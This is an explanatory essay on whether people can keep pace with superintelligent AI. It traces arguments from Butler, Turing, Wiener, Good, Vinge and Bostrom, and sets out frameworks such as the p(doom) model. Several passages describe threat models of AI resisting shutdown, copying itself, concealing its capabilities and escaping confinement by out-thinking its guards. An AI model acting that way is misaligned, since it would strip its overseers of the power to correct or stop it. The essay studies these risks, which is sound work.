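# Whether humans can keep pace with superintelligent AI, and what follows if they cannot

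## What keeping pace means, and what could follow if people cannot

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability that would greatly exceed the best human performance in virtually all areas of thought, from mathematics to persuasion. Nobody has built a superintelligent system as of December 2026, but leading AI companies say that is their goal. In October 2025, hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a statement calling for the research to stop, as one signatory explained in Asia Times. People who expect such systems disagree about nearly everything that would follow, with predictions ranging from general abundance to human extinction, but most assume that humans will not be able to keep up.

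How much that premise claims depends on the definition of superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This excluded companies and the scientific community. Bostrom argued that they can do things no single person can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also uses individuals as the comparison. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a higher standard, a system more capable than large organisations of humans. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine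 at roughly human level.) A ministry or a well-run research institute might still outperform a machine that is smarter than every individual. The DeepMind definition rules that out, so it makes part of the premise true by definition.

Those who expect the gap to open quickly usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The second then takes six months, the third takes three, and infinitely many doublings fit within two years. This is hyperbolic growth, described by dx/dt = kx², where x is ability and k is a constant. In ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, the doublings come at fixed intervals. No physical system follows a hyperbolic curve to the end. Genewein and colleagues expect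 frictions to bend it into an S-shape eventually, but they say nobody knows where the bend lies for AI research. The very rapid growth that might come before the bend is called an "intelligence explosion".

### Four abilities under one name

"Keeping pace" runs together four things that people might or might not be able to do.

- **Understanding** is following why a result holds or why a system acted as it did. A patient who follows the doctor's account of how a drug works has it.
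- **Checking** is establishing that a result is correct or an action acceptable, with or without understanding it. Anyone can try a new key in the lock without knowing how the locksmith cut it.
- **Intervening in time** is stopping or changing a course of events before the harm is done, as a parent does who grabs a toddler at the kerb.
- **Competing** is holding one's own against a rival. A village bakery competes with the supermarket for as long as enough people still buy its bread.

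People can often understand a system, check its work, act in time, outperform it or control it without being able to do all five. A driver can understand how a car works and still brake too late. A chess grandmaster will lose every game to a phone but can still switch it off. An auditor can prove that a fraud took place, but only a year after the money has left the country. A computer can check a proof that nobody understands, and many of the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in 2026 came in a form a computer could check.

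Institutions depend on this separation. Rost (2026) gives the example of central banks in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Few legislators could set interest rates competently, and the bank's reasoning may be opaque. But with help from staff economists, legislators can tell whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. They can also question and replace its leaders, so weakness in one safeguard does not disable the others.

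Rost distinguishes two ways that understanding can fail. Reasoning is opaque when people lack access to it or the tools to read it. For example, a court in Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, although its developer kept the method as a trade secret. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, so anyone with access could have followed it. Reasoning is incomprehensible when its steps exceed what a human mind can follow, even with full access. Better tools for reading the insides of AI systems would fix opacity but not incomprehensibility.

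Rost's main claim is a reason not to take comfort from the central bank example. Rost argues that the safeguards work independently of one another only because the gap in ability is modest. Each relies on the overseers' capacity to judge performance for themselves. If the gap grows wide enough, they lose that capacity, and transparency, questioning and the power to punish all weaken at once. A far more capable system could also foresee and shape the measures people use to assess its record. The argument is theoretical and concerns a single governing system, and Rost allows that several systems checking each other might change the result. It also does not fit at least one kind of work, the kind a proof checker can verify, because the verdict depends on the proof however clever its author was. Most decisions that governments and companies make have nothing like a proof checker, so whether the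 four abilities fail separately or together probably varies by field.

When people cannot compete with AI, they can also lose the chance to intervene in its decisions, even if no machine seizes control. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) point to ordinary market pressure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. A firm might want to keep people in charge of its decisions, but if its rivals gain speed by letting AI decide, it has to follow them or shrink.

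### Four outcomes

Writers describe four broad kinds of future that could follow. In the best, people live longer, richer lives and still run their own affairs. In the second, machines keep people safe and well provided for, but people no longer decide anything important. In the third, which is worse, people irreversibly lose their influence or come under the domination of AI systems or of a few humans who control those systems. In the fourth, people die out.

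The lines between these outcomes depend partly on values. Disempowerment means a lasting loss of human influence over the course of events, with or without violence, and it can happen to people who are treated well as well as to people who are oppressed. The two cases differ in whether anyone still serves people's interests, and people disagree about how much that is worth. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) compare two imperfect futures in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. In one, people have lost control of an AI that works for their welfare; in the other, they keep control of an AI that sometimes acts against them. They judge that losing control is arguably better, although it strips humankind of agency in many ways. Rost draws the opposite lesson from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if no one is able to interfere with them at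 will, even if no one does. By that standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates the people it cares for unless they can effectively contest what it does.

### The argument that most sides share

With the terms in place, the common argument is short:

1. AI will come to exceed people in speed, in numbers and in quality of thought (the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom later distinguished).
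2. People who cannot keep pace with such systems cannot correct them when they go wrong or resist them when interests collide.
3. What happens to people therefore depends on what the systems aim at, on who directs them, and on what people settled before they fell behind.

Genewein and colleagues support the claim about numbers with a calculation. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times, spending on computing power about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of the algorithms about 3 times. Together these multiply to a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. Ten more years of this growth would be enough to run ten billion copies of today's AI for every copy running now, which is more than the number of people alive. This extrapolation concerns the quantity of AI, and its quality would improve slowly if each further gain in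 ability requires exponentially more computing power. Genewein and colleagues also leave open the possibility that AI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt.

Whether people who fall behind an AI system can still correct or resist it depends on four abilities: understanding it, competing with it, checking it and stopping it in time. They could lose the first two and still correct or resist it, unless they also lost the last two. Druzin and colleagues give several reasons why unplugging a system might fail. A system with an objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the objective once it is off. It might copy itself across the internet, or conceal how capable it is until too late. It might also run so much of the power grid and the financial system that shutting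 it down would do too much harm, which would not require the system to plan or deceive. In a reply to critics of their work on AI and extinction, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself.

The conclusion depends on the AI's aims, and so on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good. The first difficulty is saying what one intends. Druzin and colleagues borrow an example from a children's book, in which the housekeeper Amelia Bedelia is told to dust the furniture and spreads fine dirt all over it. In Bostrom's better-known example, an AI told to make paper clips turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips or the machines that make them. Neither the housekeeper nor the AI has to be malicious for this to happen. A second difficulty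 is that what a user intends may not be good. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines alignment as good behaviour by the values of some other entity, which can be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Growiec and Prettner count a system as aligned only if its goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. An AI that carries out a dictator's wishes is aligned under the looser ARCHES definition but not under Growiec and Prettner's.

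What people settled beforehand is thought to matter because a system pursuing a goal will tend to resist a change of goal, since the change would defeat the goal it has now. Once people can no longer overrule the system, they cannot learn from their mistakes in designing it. This reasoning has led to interest in corrigibility, the property of accepting correction.

### What each outcome still needs

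Nothing in the three steps says whether things go well or badly. Growiec and Prettner's model makes this easy to see. They follow a tree with four branchings. Let p₁ be the probability that AI arrives which does every economically valuable task better than people. Let p₂ be the probability that it then takes over, so that the most important decisions pass to AI and people can no longer interfere. Let p₃ be the probability that its goals are misaligned. And let p₄ be the probability that an AI with good goals at the start cannot be corrected when those goals turn out to need it. Then

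p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where doom covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. With every probability at one half, the two terms come to 12.5% and 6.25%, or about 19% in all.

If we grant the shared premise completely, setting p₁ and p₂ to 1, the probability of doom becomes p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄. If misalignment and incorrigibility each have a probability of 5%, doom has a probability of just under 10%. If each has a probability of 90%, doom rises to 99%, even though people have fallen equally far behind in both cases. These numbers are only illustrative, and Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four separate probabilities. But the formula shows that, once the shared premise is granted, the result depends almost entirely on the premises about aims and correction.

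For people to flourish and still run their own affairs, either they must still be able to check AI and intervene after they can no longer understand it or compete with it, or the AI that decides for them must aim to give them a say and stay open to correction. Human control may also limit abundance. In Growiec and Prettner's model, explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If people stay in control, growth still speeds up, but by less.

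A future in which machines look after people requires either that the machines' aims include human welfare but not human self-rule, or that people have willingly handed over their decisions. The aims must also stay good. Growiec and Prettner imagine an AI whose operations emit a pollutant that seems harmless for years. If the AI cannot revise its objective when the danger is discovered, a well-meant arrangement ends in human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

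Domination depends more on who directs the machines. It can happen even if alignment succeeds, when the systems do exactly what a small group wants and nobody outside the group can match them. It can also happen if AI pursues goals of its own that lead it to push people aside but don't require killing them.

Of the possible outcomes, extinction requires the most specific assumption beyond people falling behind. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the case for it to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Falling behind bears on the first premise, but the second needs its own defence, which usually concerns resources. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), proponents hold that most goals an out-of-control superintelligence might pursue require abundant energy and computing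 infrastructure, which people need or stand in the way of. This defence also assumes that greater intelligence does not bring greater kindness. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a Kantian tradition in ethics denies this, because it holds that more rational beings better understand what is moral and are better able to act on it.

Keeping pace would not guarantee survival. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) sorts possible extinctions by whether anyone intends them. That intent can come from states, institutions or individuals as well as from AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* allows for a case in which humanity could prevent its extinction at every point but never does.

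Arguments about these further premises are mostly about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and find where optimists and pessimists disagree. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample. The method may also miss some moral conflict because speakers often leave their values unstated, although it is designed to reconstruct unspoken premises. Still, the two guests Koçak and colleagues examine most closely, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover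 from a catastrophic failure with the help of other, well-behaved AI.

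## 1863 to 1965: the first arguments that machines would outrun their makers

People were arguing about whether machines would improve too fast for humans to keep up long before electronic computers existed. Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, argued that they would in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. His letter applied Darwin's theory to steam engines and watches.

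### Butler and Turing expect machines to rule

Butler compared two rates of change. Machinery had advanced in "gigantic strides" from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants changed slowly. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People also kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for them what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race."

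Butler thought the machines would probably rule kindly, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them and could no more do without humans than humans could do without livestock. In his view, people would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would be better off than in their present wild state. But the machines would depend completely on people only until they could reproduce, and Butler observed that machines were already helping to make other machines and that people had every interest in taking this further.

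Samuel Butler's 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines" ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler added that if this is impossible, our servitude to machines has already begun. He was at least half joking (he also looked forward to courtship between steam engines), but he made the serious point that people can lose the power to intervene by coming to depend on something, even if it never resists them.

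Butler did not explain how machines might improve without people, and his timescale was "ages". The mathematician Alan Turing expected a much shorter wait. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he proposed educating a machine like a child. It would remember every statement it had heard and every move it had made in games. Before each choice it would look up similar situations and prefer whatever had turned out well. A schoolmaster would train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing wanted the schoolmaster not to know the machine's inner workings in detail, since otherwise the lessons might simply build in a planned result. The schoolmaster would therefore judge the machine only by its behaviour.

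At the end of the talk, Turing assumed that such machines were possible and asked what would follow. He said intellectuals would fear for their jobs but would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep their intelligence "up to the standard set by the machines". Once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had developed the ideas of his letter.

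Before that "therefore", Turing had given reasons to expect cleverer machines, but no reason why they would end up in charge. In a BBC lecture of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he considered a case in which people kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, 2019). Even then, Turing said, humans would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. In this case people fall behind the machines but can still intervene. *A Heretical Theory* does not explain why turning off the power would stop working.

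### Wiener separates speed from intelligence

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that machines might outrun their makers even if they were not cleverer than anyone. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He presented the argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May.

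In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that machines can produce only what people put into them, so people can always interfere with them or change their policy. He conceded that people can perhaps, in principle, comprehend every element of a machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but argued that they might do so only after the machine has finished its work, or even generations afterwards.

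The rest of Wiener's argument is about timing. Machines already performed some tasks far faster and more precisely than people, without being more intelligent. People might therefore understand how a machine had done a task only long after it was over, when even sound criticism could be too late to change anything. Wiener concluded that to prevent disasters, human understanding has to develop *pari passu*, or in step, with the machine's performance. He compared the problem to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can react to what he sees and stop.

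Wiener wrote no formula, but his condition fits on one line. Let T be the time a process takes to do irreversible harm. People keep control of it only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ < T,

where t₁ is the time they need to notice that something is wrong, t₂ the time to understand it and t₃ the time to act. The machine's intelligence does not appear in the condition. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes a second and a half to react will cover 45 metres before the brakes begin to work. A faster machine makes T smaller, and a more complicated one makes t₂ larger. Either change can cost people control of a machine that is stupid by any general standard.

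Wiener demanded slightly too much when he said that human understanding must keep up with the machine. A reliable warning and a quick switch would often be enough, as when someone who smells smoke turns a machine off before asking why. But he also explained why the warning might be missing. Human action, he wrote, is a feedback process, in which people act, observe the result and correct themselves. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be perfectly healthy but who cannot stand because the patient cannot sense where the limbs are. People may likewise have full power to stop a machine and yet "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

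Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsaleable bottles pile up and bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The example supports the point about feedback better than the point about speed, because six months is long enough to understand a bottle factory and a weekly stock count would have saved the business.

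Nuclear weapons fit the point about speed much better. Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, a president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return, whereas missiles required a decision within minutes and nobody could recall them. Wiener also noted that nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them. The machine would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points by sacrificing national survival.

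Wiener's evidence that machines could already surpass their makers came from checkers. The simplest game-playing programs scored each legal move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, then chose the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviewed its past games, worked out which weights fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and played on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer. It was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout. Chess programs had reached only the level of a fair amateur.

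Wiener said that these programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The phrase is too strong if it suggests that the makers could not stop them. Someone who loses to his own checkers program can no longer predict its moves, but he can still read its weights and turn it off. Wiener made a sounder claim when he wrote that programming of this kind leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. This lack of understanding makes t₂ in the formula longer.

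The paper's second argument is about obedience. Wiener wrote that slave-owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence does not go with complete subservience. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and that as machines worked at higher and higher levels, the rule of machines that Butler foresaw would come nearer. This argument relies on an analogy with people who had wishes of their own. The timing argument does not need that analogy, and it works even if the human brain remains better than machines at some level of thought for a long time, as Wiener expected.

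Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is what they "really desire" and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The less people can intervene, the more they depend on alignment, because they cannot make up for a rough statement of what they want by correcting the machine as it runs.

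One fast device can monitor another and react in time, as a fuse protects a circuit, but somebody still has to decide beforehand what should trigger it, and can get that wrong too. Wiener did not regard disaster as inevitable. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude, and called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

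### Samuel replies that a machine has no will

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his argument, that any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer, or subsidiary intentions it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

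This answers the comparison with slavery well. A Greek philosopher in a Roman household wanted things for himself, and Wiener gave no independent reason to think a machine would. It also answers anyone who took Butler's ruling machines literally.

Samuel's reply does not answer the argument about timing. Even if he is right about everything and the bottle factory has no will, it makes bottles because its owner wanted them and continues because nobody has told it to stop, so the owner still goes bankrupt. Wiener even assumes Samuel's view in his warning about purposes, which concerns the purpose that people put into the machine.

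The claim that nothing comes out that nobody put in can also mean two things. One is that the program's behaviour follows entirely from its rules and the games it has played, which is true of the checkers program. The other is that the programmer knows in advance what will come out, which is false, because a programmer who could foresee the program's moves would not lose to it. Only the second meaning would reassure someone who has to decide when to intervene. Samuel concedes part of this when he refers to subsidiary intentions. A program told to maximise the output of bottles might, by following its rules, arrive at the aim of buying up all the glass in the region, although nobody had written that down.

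Samuel returned to the subject two decades later, in 1981, when he drafted comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a much calmer paper that Wiener had written in the early 1950s. He described the later Wiener as having an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judged the fears "largely unjustified". In one draft he also credited the computer with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, but he did not connect this with whether people could react in time. He endorsed the younger Wiener's view that a machine is dangerous only as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". That danger includes the case of the bottle factory, whose owner is harmed by a stupid instruction.

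Samuel's appeal to experience is stronger. Computers had been in use for decades and had, in his judgement, done a great deal of good. That record counts against predictions of an early catastrophe, but it is a weaker test of Wiener's condition, because Samuel also noted that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined still did not fully exist.

### Good lets machines design machines

The British statistician Irving John Good wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that the saying about computers doing only what their programmers tell them to do had "begun to wear thin", because computers could now play draughts and prove simple theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. One such proof showed that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. The two match in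 two sides and the angle between them, so the angles at the base must match too.

Good was mainly interested in what would happen once machines could design other machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report for IBM, he had written that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. He thought this could lead to utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

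In the 1962 essay, Good thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce the latent intelligence of a human baby, and spending a little more would produce that of the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before, with "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". The machines could also link up and act as one, whereas human committees have to communicate through slow speech.

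Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted the world eventually to have a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, and supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two would choose to merge. He also accepted that machine intelligence might peak well below human genius, though he thought this unlikely.

Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Like Bostrom's definition three decades later, this compares the machine with individuals. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably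 be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

The definition practically guarantees the first two steps, but the third does not follow from them. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% better than itself, the second designs one 25% better, the third designs one 12.5% better, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever two and a half times as good as the first. An explosion requires the gains to hold up, or shrink slowly enough, as the work gets harder, and Good gave no evidence on whether they would. Even without an explosion, people would still be behind, because the definition puts the first machine far ahead of them.

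The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. Wiener thought raw speed was enough to make a machine dangerous, but Good doubted that it was enough to make one ultraintelligent. He wrote that computers would probably gain a million-fold advantage over the brain in the rate of their pulses, but that the brain does an enormous number of things at once, so an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do the same.

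Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage often leave out this condition. It is odd because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would have no reason to trust its advice unless it were already docile, and Good did not provide a way to check advice from a machine far cleverer than they were.

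Good nonetheless wanted the machine built soon. His paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He said little to support this beyond remarking that the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely" and might solve problems caused by "microbes and men". The claim is in tension with his condition that the machine be docile, because building it early leaves less time to learn how to control it. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine could do harm instead. He also noted that people might become redundant.

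Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. The writer Vernor Vinge quotes that forecast in *Technological Singularity* and complains that Good described the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences.

By then Good may have been growing more pessimistic. The evidence comes from *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary film-maker James Barrat. After Good died, Barrat visited Virginia Tech, where Good had spent his later career, and spoke to Good's friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's long-time assistant, gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had written in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award but that nobody had read out at the ceremony.

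In the note, which Barrat quotes, Good writes about himself in the third person. He recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, places it in the Cold War, and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks international competition keeps people from preventing a takeover by the machines, and adds, "He thinks we are lemmings." In 1962 Good had expected an American and a Russian machine to end their makers' rivalry by joining together, but by 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to stop people from holding the machines back.

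## 1993 to 2014: how faster thinking was argued to become an unbeatable lead

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, presented his essay *Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In it he argued that competition made superhuman AI impossible to avoid, five years before Good wrote that international competition kept people from preventing a takeover by machines. Vinge expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

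Vinge based his expectation of very rapid change on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, in which changes are tested on living bodies over many generations. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines that could simulate outcomes much faster still would leave people as far behind as people had left the animals.

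He also thought that if people could build such machines, they would. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He wrote that this would hold even if every government understood and deeply feared the threat. For a similar reason, he rejected building safety rules into the machines. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous model.

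Vinge showed that each competitor has a reason to continue, but that does not make the outcome inevitable. Countries sometimes give up an advantage when they can verify that their rivals are doing the same, and Vinge did not discuss whether anyone could detect cheating on a ban. He did say his prediction could fail if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed. In that case, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain, and progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to continue it.

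### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming. But he argued that although people would no longer be able to compete with the machines, they could confine them, examine what they produced and use it safely.

Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way to escape.

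A year has about 8,766 hours, so the time that a fast mind needs for a year's thinking is easy to work out:

| Speed compared with a human | Real time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one real week |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 8.8 hours | 19 years |
| 10,000 times | 53 minutes | 190 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds | 19,000 years |

Vinge's prisoner could therefore spend three years planning an escape in about a minute and a half of the guards' time. To limit it to a month of thought, the guards would have to switch it off after 2.6 seconds, which they could do with an automatic timer but not by watching a screen.

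The difference in speed also hinders the prisoner. If a guard takes one minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost two years for the reply. Persuading a guard to open the door would take a very long time by the prisoner's clock, although the prisoner would have years to polish each sentence. Speed helps much more if the prisoner can escape by thought alone, for example by finding a mistake in the software that confines it, but this assumes that there is a mistake to find. Vinge wrote that there was "little doubt" of an escape, but gave no reason to think that every prison has a flaw.

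### Speed, numbers and quality

Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would also mean thinking better, though he found it hard to say precisely what that would be like. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, clearly expecting the answer to be no.

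The dog example also shows that the prison argument depends on the prisoner being able to escape if given enough time. Readers believe in the escape because they imagine themselves as the prisoner, and a person might well find a way out after years of trying. Speed shortens the time a mind needs for things it could eventually do anyway, so Wiener's checkers program would not plan an escape however fast it ran.

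Bostrom added numbers to this distinction in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the third chapter from Katja Grace's online reading group, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do intellectual work that other animals cannot. The collective form widened his 1998 definition, which had excluded groups.

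The guide compares these forms to a baker learning to bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. More workers help less than faster ones when a task is hard to divide. Someone who thinks and works ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately may find it only a little sooner than one. Large groups also lose time communicating. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the company can respond no faster than the employee standing nearby, and it can help that employee respond more cleverly only through procedures it wrote months earlier.

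People dispute how much extra minds would add to research. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter reported that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. The commenter blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot keep track of most of what others find. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought instead that scientists had made the easy discoveries first. An early paper had needed only a simple experiment, but each later one was much harder.

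The count is weak evidence because the commenter did not post the data behind it. But the two explanations have different consequences for AI. If organisation is the problem, a million AI researchers that share goals and memories might avoid much of it. If the remaining discoveries are harder, a million AI researchers would run into the same difficulty as a million people.

Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two. A fast mind, for instance, could use its extra thinking time to design a better mind. This works only if the fast mind is already capable of such research, which a sped-up dog's mind would not be.

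### Neurons against electronics

Bostrom listed ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage, including these figures on hardware:

| | Human brain | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of a basic element | about 200 per second | about 2 billion per second |
| Speed of signals | at most 120 metres per second | up to 300 million metres per second |
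| Largest system with a 10-millisecond round trip | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres |
| Number of elements | just under 100 billion neurons | no limit until very high physical ones |

The size limit in the third row follows from the signal speed. A round trip of ten milliseconds leaves five milliseconds each way, and at 120 metres per second a nerve signal covers 60 centimetres in that time. A ball that wide has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic mind with the same delay could be as large as a dwarf planet.

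Slow neurons also limit the brain to at most about a hundred sequential operations in under a second, so it has to do many things at once. Many useful algorithms can't be split up this way because each step needs the result of the last. People can also hold only four or five items in working memory, and one estimate puts an adult's long-term memory at about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone could store in 2014. Other advantages of computer hardware include reliability and not getting tired.

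The other five advantages concern software. Programmers can experiment with changes to a digital mind much more easily than with changes to a living brain. They can also copy it, whereas a human child starts out helpless and without its parents' knowledge. Copies with the same goal would not need to argue about what to do. A billion copies could merge their records every hour, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned. Designers could also give a digital mind special machinery for programming or business strategy, comparable to the machinery that makes seeing effortless for people.

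A digital mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a human, even though Bostrom's figures for neurons and processors differ by that factor. In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, he put the advantage of an artificial neuron at a factor of a million and added that better designs and learning algorithms might matter even more. He also acknowledged in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers.

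The language models that people use in 2026 show that a machine's thinking can be much less fast than its parts. Such a model typically writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece takes billions of arithmetic operations. A model that wrote 100 words a second would be 40 times as fast as a person, who speaks about 150 words a minute, but far short of ten million times as fast. Words per second are an imperfect measure of thought, since one mind may need many more words than another to reach the same conclusion.

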